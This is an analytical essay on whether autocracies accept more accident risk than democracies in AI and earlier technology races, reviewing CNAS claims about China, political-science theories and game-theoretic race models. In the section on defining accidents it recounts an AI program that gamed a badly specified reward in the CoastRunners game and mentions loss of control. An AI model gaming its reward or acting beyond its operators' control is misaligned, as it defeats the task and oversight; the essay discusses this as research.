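# Regime Type and the Acceptance of Accident Risk in AI and Earlier Technology Races

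## The claim, the counterclaim and what would count as evidence

A technology race is a competition in which states or companies expect a large advantage from getting a technology first. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons and to put people into space. The United States and China are now racing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Racing can reduce safety, because a rival may pull ahead while a competitor spends time on testing. Analysts disagree about whether competitors' political systems affect how much accident risk they accept. Democracies have contested elections, independent courts and a free press, all of which can hold leaders accountable for a disaster. Autocracies, where citizens cannot remove their leaders in free and contested elections, mostly lack these checks. One might therefore expect autocracies, of which China is the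 most important in AI, to race more recklessly.

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023) that the danger of AI accidents "is most severe in China".

### The argument and the reply

Drexel and Kelley begin with a 2022 Ipsos poll in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. They trace the gap to what they call "disaster amnesia", in which the Chinese government suppresses news of accidents and falsifies death tolls to protect itself from criticism. Citizens therefore don't learn what went wrong and can't press for reform, and business owners get away with neglecting safety. In their account, American disasters do lead to reform. After a train carrying toxic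 chemicals derailed near East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, state legislators were soon working on new safety rules.

The next factor is ambition. China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, and they argue that a challenger usually has far more appetite for risk than the incumbent. The last factor is how officials handle accidents. Chinese officials endanger their careers by passing bad news upwards, so small failures grow into large ones. In the 1990s, local officials suppressed evidence for years while contaminated blood spread HIV. For about four months, the government hid the SARS outbreak that began in 2002, and it took weeks to acknowledge that COVID-19 was spreading between people.

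Drexel and Kelley also answer two objections. The first is that China regulates AI more readily than the United States does. They reply that it does so mainly to keep companies subservient and to suppress information that threatens the regime. Sheehan writes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that AI safety has since moved up Beijing's list of priorities, though it remains bound up with geopolitical competition. The second objection is that China trails in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Drexel and Kelley reply that developers can steal or copy a leading model and strip out its safety features.

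Some links in this chain are weaker than others. The survey shows that Chinese respondents are optimistic, but not that censorship is the cause. Decades of growth driven by new technology might explain their optimism instead, and Drexel and Kelley mention that growth themselves. Some of their examples are national policies rather than technical accidents, such as Mao Zedong's campaign of forced industrialisation, the Great Leap Forward, which caused a famine. The point about ambition also doesn't depend on autocracy, since a democracy that had fallen behind would have the same motive to cut corners.

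The claim has nonetheless persisted in Washington. Drexel and Caleb Withers repeated it in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), writing of the "outsized likelihood of AI catastrophes originating from China". CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) calls China's deficient safety culture "likely the greatest risk vector" and argues that spreading American AI faster than China spreads its own might therefore do more good than limited diplomatic agreements on safety. If Chinese developers are no more accident-prone than American ones, this particular argument for racing is much weaker, and the accident risk that racing itself creates remains.

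Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the premise does not fit the record well. In an interview with Schmidt Sciences, the organisation behind his research fellowship, he said that China has "achieved a remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power, two industries where one would expect censorship to do real damage. When the US Federal Aviation Administration was helping India improve airline safety, it pointed to China as a model.

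His explanation bears directly on disaster amnesia. Chinese aviation staff used to fear punishment for reporting mistakes. According to Ding's early interviews, the authorities overcame this fear by punishing failure to report more heavily. International industry associations also press weak airlines and reactor operators in private, where firms will share safety data they would never publish. If that is right, regulators and companies can learn from failures the public never hears about. This may not carry over to AI. One airline's crash hurts the reputation of every airline, which gives the industry a motive to police its weakest members. AI companies may not feel the same pressure.

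### What counts as an accident, and what counts as an autocracy

Accident risk is the chance and size of unintended harm. It excludes deliberate acts such as the bombing of Hiroshima but includes events such as the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station. According to a CNAS commentary (2025), that accident shattered the country's optimism about nuclear energy. Ding gives a much smaller example from AI. OpenAI, an American AI company, trained a program to collect points in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners, but the designers specified the reward badly, and the program scored best by repeatedly crashing into the same few buoys. Nobody was hurt, and anyone could have switched the program off. Ding worries that the same flaw in a system with real work to do could lead to loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and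 they cannot readily stop it.

The size of an accident matters as much as its probability. As a CNAS commentary (2022) put it, a dull film recommendation is a tolerable failure. But machine-learning systems are just as fragile in military settings, where information is poor and pressure is high.

Misuse differs from accident because someone intends the harm. Drexel kept the two apart in Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, putting new weapons and surveillance in one category and technical failures, such as a weapon that mistakes a school for a bunker, in another. The Foreign Affairs article is less careful. Its warning signs include drug researchers who used AI to generate 40,000 potential biochemical weapons in under six hours. That exercise harmed no one, and the danger is that someone might repeat it intending harm. Another warning sign is NotPetya, malicious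 software that Russia launched against Ukraine in 2017 and that spread to computers across the world. It combines misuse and accident, since the attack was deliberate and the wider spread was presumably accidental.

The distinction between deliberate harm and accidents matters because a government can be prone to one and not the other. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a CNAS report on Chinese AI, argues that the technology's most significant risks "are products of the political system" behind it. He mostly means deliberate acts by the Communist Party, such as censorship, espionage and cyberattacks. A state could do all of these and still run its reactors and AI laboratories with great care.

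The word "catastrophe" also needs care. Drexel and Withers's CNAS primer defines one as an event that demands the highest level of state response, whose effects the state at first cannot manage or mismanages, and which causes large losses of life or economic vitality. Part of the primer's conclusion follows from this definition, because a government that handles crises badly will turn more of its accidents into catastrophes, even if it has no more accidents than others and its leaders are no more willing to take risks.

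"Autocracy" is no simpler to define. Regime type means the way a state's rulers gain, keep and lose power, and political scientists mostly measure it with two datasets. The older one, Polity, gives each state a yearly score from −10 to +10, based on how the state chooses its chief executive, what limits the executive faces and how open political competition is. It doesn't score press freedom or other civil liberties, which is a problem for studying accidents because Drexel and Kelley's mechanism depends on the press.

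The newer one, V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), does cover the press. It draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines an electoral part, which covers the quality of elections and freedom of expression, association and the media, with a part on courts, legislatures and the rule of law. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, use the same data to sort states into four types:

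| Type | What defines it | Examples at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | China, North Korea, Saudi Arabia |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, but not free and fair enough, or too little freedom of expression and association | Russia, Singapore, India |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections | United States, United Kingdom, Brazil |
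| Liberal democracy | The same, plus effective courts and legislature and protected civil liberties | Japan, Germany, South Korea |

The table shows that one label can cover very different regimes. Few people would expect Singapore and Russia to run a chemical plant in the same way. China has a ruling party, Saudi Arabia has a ruling family, and North Korea comes close to a pure personalist regime, an autocracy in which one ruler decides without an effective check from a party or the military. The political mechanisms that might keep a leader from gambling differ from one country to the next.

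Democracies are no more uniform than autocracies, and a country's classification can change. In Nord and colleagues' classification, the United States stopped being a liberal democracy in 2025, for the first time in over 50 years, and its score for legislative limits on the president fell by a third in a single year. The line between democracies and autocracies is also uncertain. Their best estimate is 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, but allowing for measurement error, the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

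A democracy's institutions also do not reach every decision made inside it. Democracies run closed programmes, state projects that work in secret with little or no outside review, and private companies can escape public control too. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that in American AI, technologists, rather than democratic deliberation, are setting the level of risk the country will tolerate, and it likens the result to the risk scales of autocratic societies. The comparison is polemical, but it identifies a problem for testing the regime hypothesis, because what a national score measures may have little to do with how a particular laboratory makes its decisions.

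### One crash, three explanations

Even if we accept the labels and find that autocracies had more accidents, that wouldn't show that their leaders were more willing to take risks. The finding would have three possible explanations.

Risk acceptance is the accident risk that decision-makers knowingly take on for the sake of a goal. It depends on how big they think the risk is and how much of it they will tolerate. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of American national security professionals, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. Competence is how well a state manages the risk it has taken on. Concealment is withholding information about hazards or accidents from the public, other officials or other states.

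A single accident can support all three. In July 2011 two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, in eastern China, on a network the government was rapidly expanding. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2011), an American foreign-policy think tank, blamed the breadth of China's ambitions, which had "simply outpaced its ability to plan, operate and staff" its projects safely. If officials knew this and pressed on, Wenzhou is a case of risk acceptance. But a second commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2011) describes the control system that the railway ministry had developed for the new lines, which in theory made a collision impossible. If officials believed this, they thought they were taking almost no risk, and the crash reflects incompetence instead. Afterward, Beijing moved quickly to control the news (without much success), pointed to the foreign origin of its train technology,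 and, as Drexel and Kelley note, buried the wreckage. This concealment can't have caused the crash, though the hiding of earlier faults might have, and it could make another crash more likely.

The three can also conflict. If officials hide bad news from their superiors, as Drexel and Kelley say Chinese officials do, leaders may not know how large a risk they are running. They will preside over more disasters without knowingly accepting more danger than a democratic leader would. Much of the Foreign Affairs argument is of this kind, since its evidence on crises concerns competence and concealment. Only its passages on optimism and ambition address how much risk leaders are willing to accept.

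### Four questions, and the trouble with answering them

Telling these explanations apart takes the same few facts about each historical case.

Evidence that decision-makers accepted a risk has to show what they knew beforehand, because otherwise recklessness can't be distinguished from ignorance. It also has to show which decision-makers accepted it. Xi Jinping has called for a balance between safety and development in AI, but according to the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and politics, companies and provincial governments often override safety in practice. A province may therefore accept a risk that Beijing has not.

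It matters who bore the risk. Elections can only protect people who have a vote, and leaders may be careful with their own lives and with those of voters who can remove them, but much less careful with conscripts, remote villages or foreigners.

Comparisons of regimes should account for whether each state was ahead or behind in the race. If laggards take more chances than leaders, some of the apparent effect of autocracy will be an effect of position.

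Another question is what the state disclosed and changed after an accident. The two don't always go together. A government can publish a frank inquiry and carry on as before, or, as in Ding's account of Chinese aviation, improve safety a great deal while telling the public very little.

Even with those answers, inference is hard. About ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, and only a handful have launched people into orbit, so one unusual programme can change the result of any comparison. Records are also missing, and not at random. A state that hides its accidents will seem to have fewer of them, so a clean record is more ambiguous when it comes from an autocracy than from an open society. Airliner crashes are harder to hide than some other accidents because they leave bereaved families and often foreign witnesses, so Ding's aviation evidence deserves more trust than, say, an official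 count of laboratory leaks would. Secrecy also distorts the records of democracies where their programmes were closed.

States differ in more than regime type. To explain why people expect trouble from China, Ding mentions Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, together with the gas leak at Bhopal, in India. The Soviet Union was an autocracy, but India in 1984 was a poor country with contested elections, which suggests that poverty and weak regulation can produce a catastrophe without dictatorship. Period matters too, since engineers and governments everywhere tolerated hazards in the 1950s that they would not tolerate now. China today is an autocracy, became prosperous only recently, and is behind in the race for frontier AI. Each of those facts is a reason to expect more accidents there, and studying China alone can't separate their effects. The most useful cases are those in which these factors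 don't all occur together: an autocracy in the lead, a democracy that has fallen behind, a secret project inside an open society, or a country whose regime changed while its reactors stayed the same.

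## Why political institutions might change the risk a state accepts

Political scientists have several theories about how institutions affect the way leaders handle danger. Most of the evidence comes from earthquakes, floods and famines, which happen often enough to study statistically. When governments decide how strictly to enforce building codes, for example, they are deciding how much earthquake risk other people will live with. Extending this evidence to reactors or AI laboratories is an inference, and it is safer for some theories than for others.

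### How many supporters a leader needs

Selectorate theory is the most general argument that democracies accept less risk. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes a political system by the size of two groups. The selectorate (S) is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition (W) is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Both are large in a democracy and small in a military junta. A one-party state with staged elections can have a very large selectorate and a very small coalition.

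The size of a leader's coalition affects whether private payments or public goods are the cheaper way to keep its loyalty. Safety is largely a public good, since a reactor's containment building protects everybody downwind, whoever they support. Suppose a leader can spend $1 billion on either payments to supporters or a safety programme. If 1,000 generals and party bosses share the money, each gets $1 million, and hardly any safety programme would be worth that much to them. If 10 million voters share it, each gets $100, and a programme that makes everyone noticeably safer may well be worth more. The leader does better with the public good once its value to each supporter exceeds the budget divided by W, the size of the coalition.

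Quiroz Flores and Smith (2013), in *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters*, tested the theory on 1,111 leaders who held office between 1961 and 2004. In their estimates, a democratic leader's risk of losing office nearly doubled when 10,000 people died in natural disasters. The death toll made almost no difference to an autocrat's risk. Disasters also killed more people in states with small coalitions, where greater wealth did not reduce deaths as it did in democracies.

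These estimates are less firm than they sound. Only about 0.2 percent of the democratic cases involved at least 10,000 deaths, so the doubling is mostly an extrapolation from smaller disasters. When Quiroz Flores and Smith compared each country only with itself over time, the effect of coalition size on deaths was no longer distinguishable from chance, partly because few countries change their institutions much. The estimates rest mostly on comparisons between countries. These allow for income and population, but democracies differ from autocracies in many other ways.

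### Bad news and the people who can act on it

A leader can only respond to a danger that somebody reports. Sen (1999) argues in *Democracy as a Universal Value* that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. He mainly contrasts India, where famines stopped after independence, with China, where nearly 30 million people died between 1958 and 1961. The Chinese government left its policies uncorrected for three years, with no opposition parties in parliament and no free newspapers to attack them. According to the book chapter *Democracies and Famines*, the free-expression organisation Article 19 had already used studies of China, Ethiopia and Sudan in 1990 to identify censorship as a cause of famine.

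The rule has exceptions, or at least hard cases. Scholars who dispute it cite Bihar in India in 1966, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, all places with elections. A government may lose less political support by letting a small group go hungry than by raising taxes or food prices for everyone else. The same reasoning applies to a hazardous plant in a remote district.

Unlike most technical accidents, famine also unfolds over months, so journalists can report the first deaths in time to prevent later ones. A reactor explosion may give no such warning, and newspapers can expose the hazard beforehand only if an insider talks. Sen's argument is therefore strongest for hazards that recur or build up slowly, such as contaminated blood or unsafe mines.

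In a democracy, an engineer who believes a project is unsafe can approach a reporter, a legislator or a court, and some of these can stop it. In 1971, while Britain, France and the Soviet Union were developing supersonic airliners, the US Congress cut off funding for the American one, partly because of its cost and partly because of concerns about noise and possible damage to the atmosphere. In an autocracy, the engineer may have only a superior to tell, and the superior's career may depend on the project. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state took grain based on those figures. Ding's account of Chinese aviation suggests that a state may still be able to correct false reporting without democracy.

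### What voters reward

The main argument on the other side is that voters give politicians little reason to prevent disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential votes in more than 3,000 American counties from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. They compared each county with itself over time to avoid mistaking lasting party loyalty for a response to spending, and they also allowed for the national swing at each election.

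Healy and Malhotra found that when disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, at a cost of roughly $27,000 a vote. They detected no gain in votes from preparedness spending.

Yet preparedness gave the public better value than relief. A 1 percent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the following cycle by an estimated 0.1 percent. Damage in the three years before each election averaged $47 billion, so the reduction came to $49 million, or about $7 for each dollar spent. Including discounted savings from later years raises the return to about $15. This is an average over projects that the government chose to fund, and the next project would probably return less. Still, the federal government was spending about $3 billion a year on relief and only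 $195 million on preparedness.

The paper's results fit poorly with the short-sightedness in its title, because voters ignored preparedness projects even when the work began and ended within one presidential term. Voters rewarded money that went directly to individuals, but relief for whole communities, such as clearing debris, did not gain the president's party votes. This fits poorly with selectorate theory, in which a large electorate is supposed to care about public goods.

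In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) think political scientists have misjudged voters on disaster prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69 percent wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief, while 20 percent wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also favoured prevention. Prevention remained more popular than relief after respondents read arguments for both, and ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says officials who spend on prevention are unlikely to face a backlash if they don't waste the money and explain why the spending is necessary.

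Both findings can be true if voters want prevention but rarely learn who provided it, which is one explanation Gilens and colleagues offer. Voters' doubts about prevention may also matter. In *Do Voters Prefer Relief Over Preparedness?*, Hartmann asked people in rural Malawi to choose between hypothetical candidates and found that they rewarded relief more than preparedness, partly because they doubted that preparedness would work. Either way, a politician in a technology race has a problem, because people can see a delay but not the accident it prevented.

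Elections also shorten leaders' time horizons. Suppose a programme carries a 1 percent chance of disaster each year. A president with four years left faces about a 4 percent chance that it happens on their watch, while a dictator who expects to rule for 20 years faces about 18 percent, so the dictator should be more careful. But few rulers of any kind can count on 20 years. In Quiroz Flores and Smith's sample, half of all leaders were out of office within about 2.6 years. The arithmetic also leaves out the pressure of a close rival, which formal models of races are designed to capture.

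### Programmes that voters cannot see

Voters, newspapers and courts can restrain only what they know about. Van Buuren, in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, argues that nuclear weapons largely escape popular control even in democracies. In every nuclear-armed state for which information is available, the executive holds the power to launch. Deterrence depends partly on bluff, which gives governments a reason to hide their plans and weaknesses. Greater threats from abroad also put more pressure on a democracy to give up some of its own checks.

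Van Buuren's essay *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* includes the risk of accidents among the basic facts that nuclear states conceal. According to van Buuren, secrecy helped expose thousands of civilians to radioactive contamination during French nuclear tests in Polynesia. France was a democracy throughout the tests, but the people who bore the risk lived on the other side of the world from Paris and made up a tiny share of the electorate.

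This suggests a closed-programme hypothesis, that a democracy's secret projects will accept roughly as much risk as an autocracy's. If so, a race erodes any advantage democracies have, because rivalry leads governments to close programmes. The best test is to compare open and closed projects within one country, where wealth, culture and the law stay roughly the same.

Secrecy in a democracy is rarely complete, which is a reason to doubt the strong version of this argument. The US Congress votes on the nuclear budget, and van Buuren acknowledges that these votes have influenced what kinds of weapons exist and how presidents might use them. People in secret programmes may also expect the files to open one day, although that can take decades and some archives stay sealed. Those who will be retired or dead by then may not worry much about it.

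### Autocrats who can lose power

Autocrats also have reasons for caution, though not always the same ones as democratic leaders. Quiroz Flores and Smith estimate that five natural disasters with no deaths raised an autocrat's risk of losing office by about 20 percent, while slightly lowering a democratic leader's. They argue that disasters crowd angry people together and weaken the police, which makes protest easier to organise. An autocrat therefore has most to fear from a disaster in a politically important place. By their account, the Chinese government made only a half-hearted effort after a 2010 earthquake in remote Qinghai but mounted a major relief operation in Sichuan in 2008, where it worried about protest.

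Fear of unrest doesn't always save lives. After Cyclone Nargis struck Burma in 2008, the ruling junta sent soldiers to break up survivors' camps. *Protecting People from Natural Disasters* (Quiroz Flores 2018) provides better evidence that fear can produce prevention. It counts the sea-level stations countries had installed, as a rough measure of protection against ocean hazards. Democracies had more stations, but leaders of all kinds installed more when the capital was near the coast, where the sea could reach the ruling coalition itself. Democracy doesn't guarantee good protection either. After Hurricanes Harvey and Irma in 2017, Quiroz Flores judged that the United States still had a poor record on preparedness.

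Autocrats also differ in how much they have to fear from their own colleagues. A minister or general will join a plot against a dictator if enough others do, but anyone who acts alone may end up in prison. Plotting is much easier when the leader doesn't personally control the secret police or senior appointments. Stalin controlled both, but Nikita Khrushchev did not, and the men who removed him in 1964 secured the KGB's cooperation first. Nearly all the top officials kept their posts afterwards, so they had little to lose by acting. Argentina's military junta removed three of its own leaders between 1976 and 1983.

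In military crises, leaders who will be punished at home for backing down can make more believable threats. Researchers who separated the types of autocracy found that democracies' threats were no more believable than those of most autocracies, although scholars had long assumed that democracies had an advantage. The exceptions were personalist regimes, some monarchies, and states that were unstable or newly democratic, whose threats were less believable.

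The same reasoning implies that a party or a junta can restrain a leader who is reckless about accidents, while nobody in a personalist regime can. A personalist ruler's subordinates also have another reason to hide bad news, because they owe their jobs to the ruler. China is therefore an important case but hard to classify. It has a strong ruling party, but Xi Jinping removed the presidential term limit in 2018, and the more power moves from the party to one man, the weaker this restraint becomes.

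The extension to accidents is shaky, though. Colleagues who can punish a leader will not necessarily punish recklessness. According to press reports after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev faced criticism at home for withdrawing the missiles, the less dangerous course. A politburo that badly wants to win a race might remove a leader for going too slowly. The theories also conflict on which autocracies to worry about. Military regimes rank lowest on Quiroz Flores and Smith's measure of coalition size, so selectorate theory implies that they protect the public least. But if what matters is whether colleagues can remove the leader, a junta should be among the more cautious autocracies.

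### Organisations and technologies

Two theories from the sociology of organisations suggest that accident risk may depend on something other than regime type. Charles Perrow developed the first, normal accident theory, after studying the Three Mile Island accident. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another too fast for anyone to intervene.

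At Three Mile Island a relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel led operators to believe it had closed. They thought the reactor had too much water when it was losing water, and cut back the emergency cooling. Each failure was minor, but together they melted part of the core. Extra safety devices don't reliably prevent such accidents, because each one adds complexity. Perrow argues that better management doesn't solve the problem either, because tight coupling requires strict central control while complexity requires people on the spot to use their judgement, and an organisation can't fully do both.

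If Perrow is right, a reactor of a given design will be about as dangerous in a democracy as in an autocracy. Politics would matter mainly in the decision to build it. Perrow thought societies should abandon both nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

High reliability theory is more optimistic. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations, including American air traffic control and aircraft carriers, that ran dangerous technologies with very few serious accidents. These organisations put safety ahead of output, had backups for people as well as equipment, trained constantly and treated small errors as warnings. Authority shifted to whoever knew most at the time, so a junior sailor who saw something wrong on a carrier's flight deck could halt operations.

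An aircraft carrier is a military organisation that the public rarely sees, so this kind of safety doesn't seem to need much day-to-day outside scrutiny. It does need people who will report their own mistakes, and they may be less likely to do so where reporting bad news ends careers. Regime type could then affect safety indirectly, by making good organisations easier or harder to build. Scott Sagan later tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow's.

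### Predictions for three kinds of accident

By these arguments, regimes should differ most in the risk they accept when an accident would hurt workers or villagers, because leaders can stay in power despite such harm. But autocrats have their own reasons to prevent, or at least hide, an accident that could bring crowds into the capital or discredit the ruling party.

The effect of political institutions is hardest to predict when an accident could kill everyone, including the leader. Self-preservation should make all leaders careful, but only if they believe the danger is real, and there is no earlier disaster for newspapers to report or voters to remember. Leaders also lose different things by holding back. An elected president who falls behind in a race may lose the next election and retire safely, while a dictator who expects prison or death on losing power may be more willing to gamble.

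| Argument | Harms workers or local people | Threatens the regime | Threatens everyone, including the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectorate theory | Democracies accept less risk | Autocrats become cautious too | Little difference |
| Free press and opposition | Democracies find and correct hazards sooner | Autocrats may learn too late | Democracies do better only if insiders speak up beforehand |
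| Voters don't reward prevention | Democracies underinvest in safety | Democracies underinvest in safety | Democracies underinvest most, as voters have no past case to judge by |
| Closed programmes | Secret projects are alike in all regimes | Secret projects are alike in all regimes | Secret projects are alike in all regimes |
| Elite accountability | Little difference among autocracies | Party and military regimes accept less risk than personalist ones | Personalist regimes are the most dangerous, as nobody can overrule the leader |
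| Normal accident theory | Depends on the technology | Depends on the technology | Depends on the technology |
| High reliability theory | Depends on the organisation | Depends on the organisation | Depends on the organisation |

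## What formal models of races say

The arguments so far concern a government that decides alone how much danger to accept. In a race, it must also guess what its rivals will do, and formal models analyse this with game theory. A modeller assigns values to winning, losing and disaster, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor can do better by changing only its own. In almost all the race models, competitors differ in ability, knowledge or how much they mind losing, but not in regime type. The models still help to identify what would have to differ between a democracy and an autocracy for one of them to accept more risk.

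### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that several later ones build on. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80 percent chance of working as intended and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

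Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level, so the gain is ε × e × safety / μ. The cost is that the team's own victory becomes more dangerous. Since each team wins one time in n, that cost is ε/n. The two balance when

safety = μ / (e × n),

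or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, the safety level is 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams the figure is 80 percent. With two teams and half the enmity, both choose complete safety. A larger μ also helps, because teams then differ more in ability and skimping is less likely to change the winner.

More competitors usually mean more danger, except when each team knows its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams gamble with safety, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a crowded field.

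### What rivals know about each other

In this model, races are more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's choose complete safety. If each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 33 percent, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. If both capabilities are public, the chance is 42 percent, because a team with a close rival has to skimp on safety to stay ahead. At low enmity, though, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

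Armstrong and colleagues assume that the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. Its "decisiveness" parameter, m, sets how reliably the better performance wins. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52 percent of the time when m is 1 and 73 percent when m is 10. Higher decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous because cutting corners is then more likely to bring victory.

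Whether openness makes a race safer also depends on decisiveness, m. When Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated a race between bitter rivals, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge until m reached about 6, and more dangerous above that. At low m, luck matters a lot, so a state that learns it is level with its rival has little to gain by skimping on safety, and one that learns it is far behind may stop competing. At high m, luck matters little, so states that learn they are close keep cutting safety to get ahead of each other.

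Their main example of dangerous secrecy is the race for intercontinental missiles. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, and Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting about production. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The Soviet Union, an autocracy, had made a democracy hurry by concealing how few missiles it had. However, the example is better evidence of haste than of accident risk, since a country can build missiles quickly without building them carelessly.

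These results all concern what rivals know about each other's strength at the start, not whether a state can see its rival slowing down and respond. Fudenberg and Koh studied that question in two models of competing firms, which they think may also apply to the United States and China. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever the danger. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster. Faster detection doesn't always help, because a firm that expects to see its rival stop may prefer to wait and stop second. But when firms trust each other's rationality and can see a halt immediately, the race stops at a definite point. Revealing who is ahead can therefore be dangerous even where it is valuable to reveal who has stopped.

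### When the laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models when two states deploy a risky technology that they are gradually learning to build. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a modest version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Waiting makes deployment safer but gives the rival a chance to finish first. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

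In a simplified version of the laggard's choice, the laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 30 percent chance of winning, a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 60 percent chance of losing anyway. If a disaster has a disutility of 1 and losing has a disutility of e, deploying has an expected disutility of 0.1 + 0.6e, so it is better than waiting when e is above 0.25. If the laggard's technology is so poor that it has only a 5 percent chance of winning, with the same chance of disaster, the expected disutility of deploying is 0.1 + 0.85e, and e has to exceed 0.67.

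A state that is hopelessly behind tends to give up, while a state that has caught up can wait a while because it can match its rival with a version it understands better. The dangerous competitor is the one in between, which has technology good enough to win and strongly fears losing. If it gambles by deploying early, it can also push the leading state to deploy early, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster that harms them both.

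Drexel and Kelley's claim that a challenger is more willing to take risks than an incumbent therefore holds only under certain conditions, none of which involves regime type.

In the model, safety research can also make a race more dangerous. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with fairly low enmity, the laggard holds back if the most powerful version of the technology has slightly more than a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. If engineers reduce that chance to slightly less than 17 percent, both states deploy that version at every stage, and the overall risk rises. Further safety improvements then lower it. The effect is weaker between bitter enemies, who may already be willing to deploy.

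### When pausing pays

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster can at most wipe out the value of a safe victory. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow a catastrophe to be much worse than losing, even when the winner takes everything. They consider a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every economically relevant area. Two states each choose to race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on expert surveys. A pausing state can still win, and its victory carries no such risk, so "pausing" in this model means developing slowly and safely. In the baseline case, racing against an equally matched rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

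A state does better by pausing once a catastrophe is bad enough. The table gives the thresholds for this, calculated from their formulas for a race in which the winner takes everything and luck plays a small part. The thresholds are multiples of the value of a safe victory, so 8.9 means a catastrophe 8.9 times as bad as a safe victory is good. The lead of 0.2 is slightly more than the boost of 0.15 that a state gets from racing.

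| State's position | Threshold if the rival pauses | Threshold if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Ahead by 0.2 | None: it always pauses | 1.4 |
| Behind by 0.2 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Two equal states will both race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, and both pause if it is more than 8.9 times as bad. In between, each wants to pause only if the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. At a ratio of 2, equal states could agree to pause, but if one is 0.2 ahead, it pauses while the other races to overtake it. Technological uncertainty makes restraint easier, because neither state can be sure that racing will succeed. Doubling the model's uncertainty parameter lowers the 8.9 threshold to 2.2.

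In practice, the key factor is leaders' own view of how bad a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived severity is rising, citing warnings from researchers, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. Most of that evidence comes from the United States, Britain and other democracies. It is much weaker evidence of what the Chinese leadership believes, and a pause between the United States and China requires both to be worried.

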